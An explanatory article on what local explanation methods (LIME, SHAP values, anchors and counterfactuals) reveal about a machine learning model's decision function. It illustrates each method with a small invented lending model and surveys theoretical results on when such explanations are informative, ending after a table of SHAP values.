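# What explanations of single decisions reveal about a model, and the expertise needed to use them

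## How single decisions are explained

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer has worked out from records of past cases. The rule turns information about a case into an output, which may be a probability, a score, or a yes or no. Lenders use such models to predict whether an applicant will repay, and some US courts use them to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Each item of information the model uses, such as income, is a feature. Researchers call the whole rule, which gives an output for every possible combination of features, the decision function. "General decision logic" means the same thing.

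Even a small model's decision function can be too large to read. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network (a model built from layers of simple connected units) to predict law students' first-year grades from three features, and it had 941 adjustable weights. A person turned down by such a model may still want to know why. Several methods now produce a local explanation, which is an account of why the model gave one particular output. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs. People disagree about how much anyone can learn about the decision function from a local explanation, and about how much training it takes to produce one or read one correctly.

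Model A is an invented lender's model, small enough to check by hand. It has three yes/no features: whether the applicant has a high income, has recently defaulted on a debt, and has a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if the borrower does not. It gives a score of 1, meaning approval, to high-income applicants without a recent default and low-income applicants with a guarantor. All others get a 0, meaning refusal.

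| High income | Recent default | Guarantor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 |
| **yes** | **yes** | **no** | **0** |
| yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| no | no | no | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 1 |

All eight combinations are equally common, so the average score is 0.5. The row in bold shows the applicant whose refusal needs explaining, who has a high income, a default and no guarantor. The score depends only on whether the applicant has a default if their income is high, and only on whether they have a guarantor if it is low.

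### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanation

Explaining Model A takes no special method, because its decision function fits in a sentence. Models simple enough for people to read in this way are called interpretable. The usual example is a short decision tree, which sorts cases by a few yes/no questions. Interpretability is a matter of degree. In the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, Molnar (2025) would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest models. In a regression with hundreds of features, a reader can still inspect each weight but can hardly take in the whole model.

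More complicated models are explained post hoc, by a separate method applied after training that leaves the model unchanged. Most such methods feed altered cases into the model, record the outputs and summarise the pattern, without examining the model's internal workings. Some are global, as when an analyst trains a short decision tree to imitate a large model, but the four best-known methods (LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations) are local.

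In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should not rest on post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the original model unnecessary, so any explanation worth having alongside the model must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a reader cannot tell whether a particular case belongs to the other 10%. Even an explanation that reproduced every output may use different features from the model. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her datasets, so an explanation that used race could reproduce the predictions fairly well and still give a false account of how the model reached them.

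Rudin's argument targets explanations that stand in for the model over a range of cases. It is weaker against a statement about one other case, which can be exactly true. There is also a factual disagreement about what lenders or courts would lose by using interpretable models. Rudin reports that complex models often have no real advantage on tables of meaningful features. In her example, a three-rule model using age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that requires more than 130 inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, object that almost no readable rule system can handle text or images. Both can be right, and credit files are more like Rudin's tables than like photographs. Lenders still use complex models, however, and have to explain the refusals.

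### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME replaces the complex model with a simple one that only has to be right near the case in question. The procedure has four steps.

1. Generate many variations of the case by altering its features at random.
2. Run each variation through the model and record the output.
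3. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the recorded outputs, so that errors on nearby variations count most.

Writing $f$ for the complex model, $g$ for the simple one and $\pi(z)$ for the weight of variation $z$, the last step looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

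where $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original case $x$ and the variation. The number $\sigma$, the kernel width, determines how far the neighbourhood extends. The analyst also caps the number of features in $g$, so that a person can take it in. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. LIME is thus a feature attribution method: it gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output.

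Model A has only eight possible cases, so random sampling is unnecessary. Suppose that each feature on which a case differs from the refused applicant halves that case's weight. The best-fitting sum is then

score ≈ 1 − 0.67 (if there is a default) − 0.33 (if there is no guarantor),

with a coefficient of zero for income. For the refused applicant it gives exactly 0, the correct score. Elsewhere it goes badly wrong. A low-income applicant with no default and no guarantor gets 0.67, and Model A refuses that person. A low-income applicant with a default and a guarantor gets 0.33, and Model A approves.

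The coefficients also depend on the width of the neighbourhood. If each difference cuts a case's weight to a tenth, default gets −0.91 and the missing guarantor −0.09. If all eight cases count equally, they get −0.5 each. So for the same applicant and the same model, the guarantor can look negligible or as important as the default, depending on a setting the applicant never sees. In his chapter *LIME*, Molnar calls the choice of neighbourhood the method's biggest problem with tabular data. The standard Python software sets the width at 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, and Molnar can find no reason for this figure. In his one-feature example, changing the width turns a positive effect into a negative one. He advises trying several widths and seeing whether the results make sense, which requires someone able to judge that.

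For tabular data, the software also draws its variations from around the centre of the training data instead of around the case. It ignores correlations between features, so some of the variations may describe people who could hardly exist. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful weighted sum, but that an analyst can measure how well the sum fits and report that figure alongside it.

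### SHAP values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted to get rid of such arbitrary settings. They used a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Their method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), treats the features of one case as the players. It divides among them the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output over a reference population, the set of cases used for comparison.

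The calculation starts from a quantity $v(S)$, the average output when the features in a set $S$ have the applicant's values and the remaining features vary as they do in the reference population. With no features fixed, $v$ is the overall average. With all of them fixed, it is the applicant's own score. The SHAP value of feature $i$, out of $n$ features, is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

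The bracket is the change in the average when feature $i$ is added to the features already fixed. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when the applicant's features are revealed one at a time in random order. A SHAP value is therefore the average change from revealing a feature, taken over all possible orders.

For the refused applicant under Model A, the averages are as follows:

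- nothing known: 0.5
- high income known: 0.5
- default known: 0.25
- lack of a guarantor known: 0.25
- income and default known: 0
- income and lack of a guarantor known: 0.5
- default and lack of a guarantor known: 0
- everything known: 0

Three features can come in six orders, and each order splits the fall from 0.5 to 0 differently.

| Order of becoming known | Income | Default | No guarantor |
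|---|---|---|---|
| income, default, guarantor | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| income, guarantor, default | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| default, income, guarantor | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| default, guarantor, income | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| guarantor, income, default | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| guarantor, default, income | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| **Average: the SHAP value** | **0** | **−0.375** | **−0.125** |

The values add up: 0.5 + 0 − 0.375 − 0.125 = 0. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and they proved that only one way of assigning the numbers satisfies it together with two other conditions. The first is that a feature missing from the case is assigned zero. The second, consistency, is that a feature's number must not fall if a change to the model raises the feature's contribution or leaves it the same, whatever the other features are. They also showed that a regression like LIME's produces SHAP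 values if the analyst replaces the distance weights with a particular set derived from the theory.

The three numbers are still hard to interpret. Income gets zero, although it determines which rule Model A applies, because its effects cancel out. When only the default is known, learning that the applicant has a high income lowers the applicant's chances, because a guarantor can no longer help. When only the lack of a guarantor is known, learning the same fact raises them, because high earners don't need a guarantor. The formula gives zero to any feature that never affects the output, but it can also give zero to a feature that does.

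SHAP assigns the missing guarantor −0.125, so it counts against the applicant. But adding a guarantor would not change the decision, because Model A refuses every high earner with a default. The value is negative because the reference population includes low earners, for whom the decision depends entirely on having a guarantor. It is correct as part of SHAP's explanation of how this result differs from the average, but an applicant who took it as advice would waste effort finding a guarantor.

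Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* warns against taking a positive Shapley value to mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction. The values also depend on the reference population that the analyst picks. Molnar recommends showing them next to plots of how the output changes with each feature, and reading the two together is harder than reading a short list of numbers.

Lundberg and Lee show that when a model is linear, meaning a weighted sum of its features, and those features are independent, a feature's SHAP value equals its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. A reader who knew that the model met both conditions, and knew the average, could calculate the weight and apply it to other people. The reader can't do this with Model A because its features interact, and complex models appeal to lenders largely because they capture interactions.

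### Anchors

A LIME explanation doesn't show where it stops applying. Ribeiro and colleagues, who also built LIME, illustrate the problem with a model that rates film reviews. For a review containing "not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader who applied that weight to a review containing "not good" would predict the model's behaviour wrongly. As a remedy, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed anchors. An anchor is a simple rule that covers the case being explained, and the model gives the same output for most inputs that meet the rule.

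An anchor is judged by its precision and its coverage. Precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same output as the case in question. The analyst sets a minimum, which is 0.95 in the original examples. Coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule. Among rules that meet the minimum precision, the best anchor is the one with the widest coverage. There are too many possible rules to try them all, so the basic search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it estimates the precision of the candidates by running random cases through the model, uses most of those runs on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, and keeps the best. It stops when the rule meets the minimum precision with high confidence.

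For the refused applicant the empty rule has a precision of 0.5, since Model A refuses half of everyone. Adding "high income" leaves it there. Adding "default" or "no guarantor" raises it to 0.75. Two conditions are enough to reach 1, and there are two ways of getting there:

- high income and a default: refused
- a default and no guarantor: refused

Each rule has perfect precision and covers a quarter of all cases, so neither is better by the method's criteria. The rule that includes income restates part of Model A's actual logic. The other is just as true, but it omits income and mentions a guarantor who could not have helped. Chance in the sampling may determine which rule the applicant receives.

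Unlike LIME, these rules make their limits explicit, so a careful reader can see that both leave three quarters of cases uncovered. Coverage was also partial in the researchers' lending example, where they trained a model of 400 decision trees to predict which loans on the website Lending Club would go bad. One anchor for a bad loan was a FICO credit score of 649 or lower. One for a good loan combined a score between 649 and 699 with a loan of 5,400 to 10,000 dollars. The researchers note that such rules describe the model for only part of its inputs, and that cases close to the boundary between outcomes may need longer rules.

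### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the case that would have received a different output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. They proposed the method for people affected by decisions, who can use it without understanding how the model works.

To find one, the computer searches for a case $x'$ that gets the desired output $y'$ and lies as close as possible to the original case $x$:

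$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises distance from the original case. The search begins with a small $\lambda$ and raises it until the output is near enough to the target. In practice, it may stop at a case that is close but not the closest. Different starting points can lead to different answers, and Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several.

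The answer then depends on how the distance $d$ is measured. They recommend adding up the changes in all features, each divided by a measure of how much that feature normally varies. This tends to yield answers that change only a few features. Their law school model shows why the scaling matters. They asked what would have given each student an average predicted grade. With plain squared distance, the search tended to change the grade-point average, whose numbers are small, and for one student it proposed an impossible grade-point average of 8.4. After rescaling, the answer for the same student was a grade-point average of 2.9 and a much higher entrance exam score.

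Model A would approve the refused applicant if they had no default. Neither of the other two possible single changes, losing the high income or gaining a guarantor, would lead to approval. The counterfactual is more useful here than the SHAP values because it describes what happens when something changes. It also has a practical drawback, which Wachter and colleagues foresaw: it may correctly identify a fact that the applicant cannot change, such as a default that is still recent.

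In a more distant counterfactual, the applicant would have been approved despite the default if they had a low income and a guarantor. Few lenders would want to give this explanation, but it reveals the part of Model A that the closest counterfactual leaves out. Someone told only about the default might reasonably conclude that income and guarantors play no role. Wachter and colleagues caution against the same inference about race. Their search proposed changing race for Black students but never for white students, although the same model made all the predictions. A counterfactual that changes race is therefore evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves it unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

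### How far a local explanation reaches

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, who also proposed counterfactual explanations, concluded in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019) that most of the methods then available were at best "locally reliable but globally misleading". They reached this conclusion by comparing post-hoc explanations to the simplified models that scientists use. Newtonian physics fails at very large and very small scales, but engineers can use it safely because they know where it fails. Similarly, a simplified account of a lending model is useful only if its reader knows which cases it holds for, where it fails and where nobody has checked. Refused applicants rarely know any of this, and according to the paper, researchers generally neglected to establish it.

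The LIME result for Model A fits the description well, since it is exact for the refused applicant but puts the two low earners in the wrong order. The description may even be too generous for the SHAP values, because the number for the guarantor is misleading about the applicant's own prospects only one step away from the actual case. The criticism largely doesn't apply to counterfactuals. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can be computed exactly, without approximation, so the concern is whether the one alternative it offers is relevant to the person who receives it. Anchors state the limits within which they apply, but it is an open question whether people respect those limits.

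A local explanation can reveal a general fault even if it is "globally misleading". Ribeiro and colleagues explained single outputs of a model that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist with 94% accuracy. The explanation gave weight to words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with religion. The researchers then found that "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and that 99% of those were in the atheist class. One explanation had raised the suspicion, but confirming it required the data and people who knew what to look for.

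How much the limits matter depends on who uses the explanation. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write that local explanations mainly concern customers, such as credit applicants, while global ones mainly concern developers, regulators and validators. Validators are staff or outside reviewers who check a model independently of the people who built it.

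Refused customers may want to understand the decision, challenge it as wrong (contestation) or find out what would bring a better result next time (recourse). For Model A's applicant, the closest counterfactual largely serves all three purposes. US law also requires lenders to give refused customers reasons. A developer looking for errors can use local explanations of odd cases, but must know the decision function to be sure the errors are fixed. A validator who saw only the applicant's SHAP values could approve Model A without noticing that it applies different rules to high and low earners. A regulator checking for discrimination has a similar problem. Wachter and colleagues advocated individual explanations, but expected large-scale statistical analysis to be better for detecting discrimination.

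## What mathematical proofs say about one explanation

Many models other than Model A, including Model B, would give the refused applicant the SHAP values 0, −0.375 and −0.125. Model B scores applicants as Model A does except in the three cases in bold, and both models approve anyone who scores above 0.5. The refused applicant is in the third row.

| High income | Recent default | Guarantor | Model A | Model B |
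|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0 | **0.25** |
| no | no | no | 0 | **0.75** |
| no | no | yes | 1 | **0** |
| no | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |

To check the SHAP values, start from the average score when some of the applicant's features are known.

| Known about the applicant | Model A | Model B |
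|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| high income | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| default | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| no guarantor | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| income and default | 0 | 0.125 |
| income and no guarantor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| default and no guarantor | 0 | 0 |
| everything | 0 | 0 |

With three features, the formula gives a weight of 1/3 to the change when a feature comes first, 1/6 to each of the two changes when it comes second, and 1/3 to the change when it comes last. For Model B this gives

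$$\begin{aligned}
\text{income:}\quad & \tfrac13(0.0625)+\tfrac16(-0.1875)+\tfrac16(0.0625)+\tfrac13(0)=0\\
\text{default:}\quad & \tfrac13(-0.1875)+\tfrac16(-0.4375)+\tfrac16(-0.4375)+\tfrac13(-0.5)=-0.375\\
\text{no guarantor:}\quad & \tfrac13(-0.0625)+\tfrac16(-0.0625)+\tfrac16(-0.3125)+\tfrac13(-0.125)=-0.125
\end{aligned}$$

The other explanations barely change either. Removing the default is still the only single change that leads to approval, since adding a guarantor would raise the score only to 0.25. Both anchors, "high income and a default" and "a default and no guarantor", still hold without exception. If weights halve with each difference, LIME's coefficient for the missing guarantor shrinks from −0.33 to −0.25, and its other coefficients stay the same.

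Yet a guarantor has opposite effects in the two models. For a low-income applicant without a default, Model A approves the loan only with a guarantor, and Model B approves it only without one.

The SHAP values do exclude some models. Subtracting their sum from the applicant's score gives the average score, 0.5, so the lender cannot be refusing everybody. But the SHAP values provide only three equations to determine the seven other scores in the table. With ten yes/no features, they would provide ten equations for 1,023 unknown scores.

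### Which models remain possible

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, built a general theory on this kind of comparison. They start from a class $\mathcal F$ of decision functions that the recipient considers possible beforehand, such as all decision trees that ask at most five questions in a row. Learning the output for case $x$ shrinks the class, and the explanation may shrink it further:

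$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F : g(x)=f(x)\}$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}} : \text{the explanation is also valid for } g \text{ at } x\}$$

Almost any explanation excludes some function, so a smaller class is not enough to count as information. A decision tree gives the same output to everyone in a group, for example, so its output doesn't respond to tiny changes in a typical case. Reporting this excludes only those trees that have a dividing line running exactly through the case. Günther and colleagues therefore look at outputs for other people. They draw a random sample $Z$ of $n$ cases from the population and ask which combinations of outputs the remaining functions can produce on it. The explanation is informative if

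$$\Pr_Z\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_Z \subsetneq \mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_Z\bigr)>0$$

An explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample on which it rules out a combination of outputs that was possible before. It is uninformative if, with probability 1, every such combination remains possible. The recipient can then conclude nothing with certainty about such a sample beyond what the output alone would have supported.

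This is a weak requirement, and whether an explanation meets it depends on $\mathcal F$. A specialist who knows how the lender built the model starts with a smaller class than the applicant does, so the same numbers can be informative to the specialist but not to the applicant. Skill in reading explanations cannot replace this knowledge. The negative results assume an honest provider and exact calculations, and presenting an explanation better cannot add information it lacks.

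### Slopes

The simplest method in the paper reports the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each feature moves away from the applicant's value. If the recipient knows that the model is a weighted sum, the gradient and the score together determine the whole decision function. But if the model may deviate from a weighted sum by wiggles, however small, the gradient is uninformative. It is also uninformative if the model may be any differentiable function (one with a slope everywhere) or a polynomial of any degree. Limiting how steep the function can be does not make the gradient informative.

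The basic proof starts with any function that gives the applicant the right score, and any random sample of other cases. Almost surely, none of these cases coincides with the applicant, so some small ball around the applicant contains none of them. The proof replaces the function inside this ball with one that has the reported slopes, and joins the two smoothly. The new function fits the explanation and still gives every sampled case its original output.

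A limit on curvature, meaning on how fast the slopes themselves can change, blocks this construction. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then for any other case $x'$

$$\bigl|f(x')-f(x)-\nabla f(x)\cdot(x'-x)\bigr|\le\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|x'-x\|^2$$

Suppose that at an applicant's current income, the score rises by 0.02 per extra £1,000, and that this slope can change by at most 0.002 with each £1,000. Another £5,000 would then raise the score by between 0.075 and 0.125, and any increase below £20,000 would raise it. Neither conclusion follows from the slope alone. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for functions with limited steepness and curvature, and for polynomials with limited degree and coefficients.

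### SHAP values and continuous features

SHAP values depend on the model's outputs across a whole reference population, so they might seem to contain more information than slopes do. Günther and colleagues show that with continuous features such as income, they are still uninformative if the model may be a decision tree of any depth. (The depth is the largest number of questions the tree asks about any case.)

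The proof uses the fact that, apart from the overall average, SHAP values depend only on the model's outputs for people who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, a random sample almost surely contains no such person. One can therefore draw a tiny box around each sampled case and assign it any output, then adjust outputs elsewhere to restore the overall average. As long as the outputs for people who share a value with the applicant don't change, the SHAP values stay the same. A deep enough tree can represent all these changes.

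Shared values are unavoidable with yes/no features, so the theorem doesn't apply to Models A and B, and their SHAP values are informative by the formal definition. But we still can't determine anything from them about the effect of a guarantor on low earners.

The proof also covers additive models, in which each feature has its own curve and the score is the sum of their heights. SHAP is most faithful for these models, because the value for income is exactly the height of the income curve at the applicant's income minus the curve's average height. But that difference does not determine the shape of the curve, and if the curves may have any number of steps, SHAP values are uninformative even for additive models.

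SHAP becomes informative once the recipient knows that the tree has depth $K$ or less. Such a tree sorts people into at most $2^K$ groups. A large enough sample can cover all the groups, leaving none that could be used to adjust the average.

SHAP is normally informative about a model that is constant on each square of a known grid, but it may not be when features are correlated. Günther and colleagues construct such a model with an average output of zero and two features that always have equal values. The SHAP values then depend on the model's outputs for feature combinations that never occur, so they rule out nothing about its behavior on real cases.

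### Anchors and closest counterfactuals

An anchor describes a region, not just a single point. If its precision is exactly 1, it is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because the recipient knows the decision for everyone who satisfies the rule. At any lower precision it is uninformative for such trees, because the sampled cases could all be exceptions. For trees of limited depth, an anchor is informative at any precision.

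For anchors, the definition is stricter than most readers would want. If 20 new applicants are drawn at random from those who satisfy a rule that predicts refusal with a precision of 0.95, the lender could approve all 20, but the probability is 0.05 to the power of 20, or about one in 10²⁶. Someone willing to reason with probabilities has learned a great deal from this rule. Günther and colleagues leave users who exclude functions with high probability instead of certainty to future research. Relaxing the definition this way helps SHAP values less. They reveal the average score, which supports statistical conclusions about large groups, but the way they divide the total among features has no similar interpretation as a frequency.

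A counterfactual explanation is informative, even for very rich classes of models, if the search is guaranteed to have found the closest counterfactual, because everyone closer to the applicant then gets the same decision as the applicant. Without that guarantee, the explanation reveals only the decision for one imaginary person, and deep trees or smooth functions can fit that decision along with any outputs for a finite sample. Practical software generally gives no such guarantee. Many tools change one feature at a time, but this doesn't solve the problem. Even the closest single-feature counterfactual gives information only about people who match the applicant on every other feature, and with continuous features a random sample almost surely contains no such people.

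The guarantee also doesn't establish that a larger increase would lead to approval, which is what many applicants most want to know. If £45,000 is the closest counterfactual for Wachter and colleagues' applicant, who earned £30,000, a smaller increase would not be enough, but an income of £46,000 might not be either. Günther and colleagues prove that even a counterfactual that may not be the closest is informative if the recipient knows its score and a limit on how quickly the score can change. Suppose instead that £45,000 is not the closest counterfactual and has a score of 0.6, approval requires more than 0.5, and the score never changes by more than 0.02 per £1,000. Every income less than £5,000 away from £45,000 then leads to approval.

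The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. Changing a function on an arbitrarily small part of the space is enough to make it satisfy each explanation, so a rich class of functions contains one that satisfies them all and still fits any given sample. Overlapping anchors are an exception, because two imperfect rules can together determine the decision for an entire region.

### Predicting the effect of a change

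An explanation that excludes something may still be of no use for a particular question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, looked at the question most applicants would ask, which is how the output responds when one feature changes a little. Their theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if it has what Lundberg and Lee called local accuracy: its numbers add up to the case's output minus the average.
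- A method is linear if, for an additive model, each feature gets the same number as it would if its own curve were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a reference case to the case being explained. LIME and plain gradients do not have both.

The theorem treats the user as someone running a statistical test. The user sees the attributions and must choose between two descriptions of the model near the case, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". For each description, take the user's chance of being right about the least favourable model that fits it. These two chances are the test's specificity and sensitivity. Tossing a coin makes both 0.5, and always giving the same answer makes one of them 1 and the other 0, so guessing always gives a total of 1. Bilodeau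 and colleagues prove that no way of reading the attributions does better:

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A model with a single feature shows why. Completeness makes the attribution equal to the applicant's score minus the average score. Suppose the applicant earns £50,000 and scores 0.5, and a fifth of the reference population earns between £45,000 and £55,000, spread evenly. Across that range, the score rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.6 in one model and falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.4 in another, so it averages 0.5 in both. If everyone else averages 0.25, the overall average is 0.3 and both models give an attribution of +0.2, whereas if everyone else averages 0.75, both give −0.2. The attribution therefore depends on the scores of people far from the applicant, even though the two models respond to income near £50,000 in opposite ways. Linearity extends the argument to models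 with many features.

The theorem requires a reference population that includes cases outside the neighbourhood in question, and a class of models rich enough to bend there. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. The methods still fail when the steepness of the models is limited.

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case for a simple family of one-feature models, $f(x)=ax^n-x$, where $n$ is a fixed power of at least 2 and $a$ is drawn at random from a bell curve. They used a reference population in which $x^n$ averages between 0.5 and 1. At $x=1$, the attribution and the slope had different signs between a quarter and half of the time.

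Real data might produce better-behaved models, so the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals. For 20 test cases per dataset, they compared the attributions with how the model's output changed when they moved a feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

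Part of the failure on the question of whether to raise or lower a feature occurs because Bilodeau and colleagues took a higher attribution as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. But SHAP compares each person with the average, so even in a weighted sum of independent features, someone with a below-average income gets a negative attribution exactly when more income would raise the output. Other researchers do make the same inference from attributions, and the theorem also covers every other way of interpreting them. Still, the experiment is weak evidence about how well a careful specialist would do on ordinary models.

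Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. Changing one entry and running the model again shows whether a guarantor would help the applicant. For a continuous feature, a few queries may miss a narrow range where the output changes, but a limit on how fast the output can change also limits how narrow that range can be. Suppose a 1% change in output matters, the feature moves by up to 5%, and the output never changes faster than the feature. According to their formula, five random queries would detect such a change 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features that move together, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect it more than 90% of the time. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features. A lender can easily run 20,000 queries, but applicants usually cannot query the model at all.

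### Approximations with different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight attribution methods, including LIME, plain gradients and the regression version of SHAP, all fit a weighted sum to the model around the case being explained. The methods disagree about the same case because they differ in which altered cases they count as its neighbourhood and in how they measure errors.

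Therefore, no method is best everywhere. Han and colleagues prove that if a simple approximation fits well in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$, the largest error that the best approximation of that kind makes across all possible inputs. If the model is itself a weighted sum, $d$ is zero and a local approximation can be right everywhere.

For Model A and weighted sums, $d$ is 0.5. A low earner with a default and a guarantor and a high earner with neither get a total score of 2 from Model A. A low earner with neither and a high earner with both get a total of 0. Each pair contains one high income, one default and one guarantor, so any weighted sum must give both pairs the same total. Model A's totals differ by 2, so the weighted sum must be wrong by at least 0.5 for at least one of the four people. Giving everyone a score of 0.5, which explains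 nothing, has the same worst error.

Even when the model is a weighted sum, the reader has to know which method produced the numbers in an explanation. Han and colleagues tested this on life expectancy figures and on 9,871 applications for home equity credit, using continuous features. Plain gradients recovered the model's weights, while LIME and SHAP, in the versions they tested, gave each weight multiplied by the feature's value. A reader who mistook one for the other would misjudge the effect of changing a feature, even though the software had worked correctly.

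Evaluations of explanations also depend on the neighbourhood. When Han and colleagues tested the methods by setting features to zero, LIME and SHAP did better than plain gradients. When they added small random changes instead, plain gradients did better than both. A provider who reports that an explanation passed an accuracy test must therefore also say how the test changed the inputs.

### Worst cases and deployed models

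A lender might reply that these proofs concern extreme functions, since no real credit model is a tree of unlimited depth and few would give nearly identical applicants different decisions. The positive theorems partly support this reply, because every trained tree has a finite depth and many networks have limited curvature.

But the recipient has to know the limit. Günther and colleagues' results are about what someone can conclude from an explanation, and an applicant who doesn't know how deep the model is must allow for the possibility that it is deep. The lender's own staff are in a much better position to know this.

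The limit also has to be tight enough to matter. The positive theorem for trees holds for any fixed depth, but its proof uses samples large enough to put a point in every group in the tree. There are 32 groups at depth 5 and more than a million at depth 20. The problem is worse for models that combine many trees. A single tree can always reproduce the sum of 400 trees of depth 5, but it may need a depth of 2,000. An explanation of such a model can meet the definition of informative yet rule out too little for anyone to notice.

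Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments give the lender's reply some support. Plain gradients and LIME did better on tables than on images, which the researchers suggest is because networks trained on tables can be quite simple. But both methods failed in many of the tests, and nobody could have told in advance where they would work without detailed knowledge of the data and the model. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful hints for someone debugging a model, who can then check them, but an applicant usually can't do that.

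### What a provider would have to disclose

A provider can make an explanation informative by disclosing a limit on the complexity of the whole model, such as its depth or curvature, or by attaching a guarantee to the individual explanation.

| Explanation | What the provider adds | What the recipient can then work out |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a radius, and a limit on how fast the slopes change within it | a range for the score after a small change |
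| SHAP values | a neighbourhood, and a limit on how far each value varies within it | a range for the scores of everyone in the neighbourhood |
| Anchor | proof that the rule has no exceptions | the decision for everyone who satisfies the rule |
| Counterfactual | proof that it is the closest one | the decision for everyone closer to the applicant |
| Counterfactual | its score, and a limit on the model's steepness | the decision for people similar to the counterfactual |

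*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) provides the guarantee for SHAP values and proves that an explanation extended in this way is informative. If the values are stable in a neighbourhood, the model's score must be too, because the values add up to the score minus a fixed average. For example, if an applicant scores 0.2 and the three values can vary by at most 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, nobody in the neighbourhood scores above 0.4, and a lender with a threshold of 0.5 refuses them all. Applicants can therefore use the guarantee to rule out changes that are too small to get them approved, but not to find a change that would be enough. The paper also warns that plots of SHAP values against a feature can still mislead if the model isn't additive.

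Producing these guarantees takes more expertise than running the standard software, because someone must analyse the model itself. Random sampling can show that an anchor's exceptions are rare but cannot prove that there are none, and finding a nearby counterfactual does not prove that none is closer. Reading the result can be much easier, because the lender can translate a limit on steepness into a sentence such as "With everything else unchanged, any income between £45,000 and £49,000 would have led to approval." The applicant can use that sentence without knowing any mathematics, but has to trust that the lender has done the analysis correctly.

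## From many explanations to an account of the whole model

One set of SHAP values fits both Model A and Model B, but a lender can produce an explanation for every applicant. These are the SHAP values for all eight kinds of applicant under Model A:

| High income | Recent default | Guarantor | Score | SHAP: income | SHAP: default | SHAP: guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 1 | +0.25 | +0.375 | −0.125 |
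| yes | no | yes | 1 | 0 | +0.375 | +0.125 |
| **yes** | **yes** | **no** | **0** | **0** | **−0.375** | **−0.125** |
| yes | yes | yes | 0 | −0.25 | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| no | no | no | 0 | −0.25 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| no | no | yes | 1 | 0 | +0.125 | +0.375 |
| no | yes | no | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | +0.25 | −0.125 | +0.375 |

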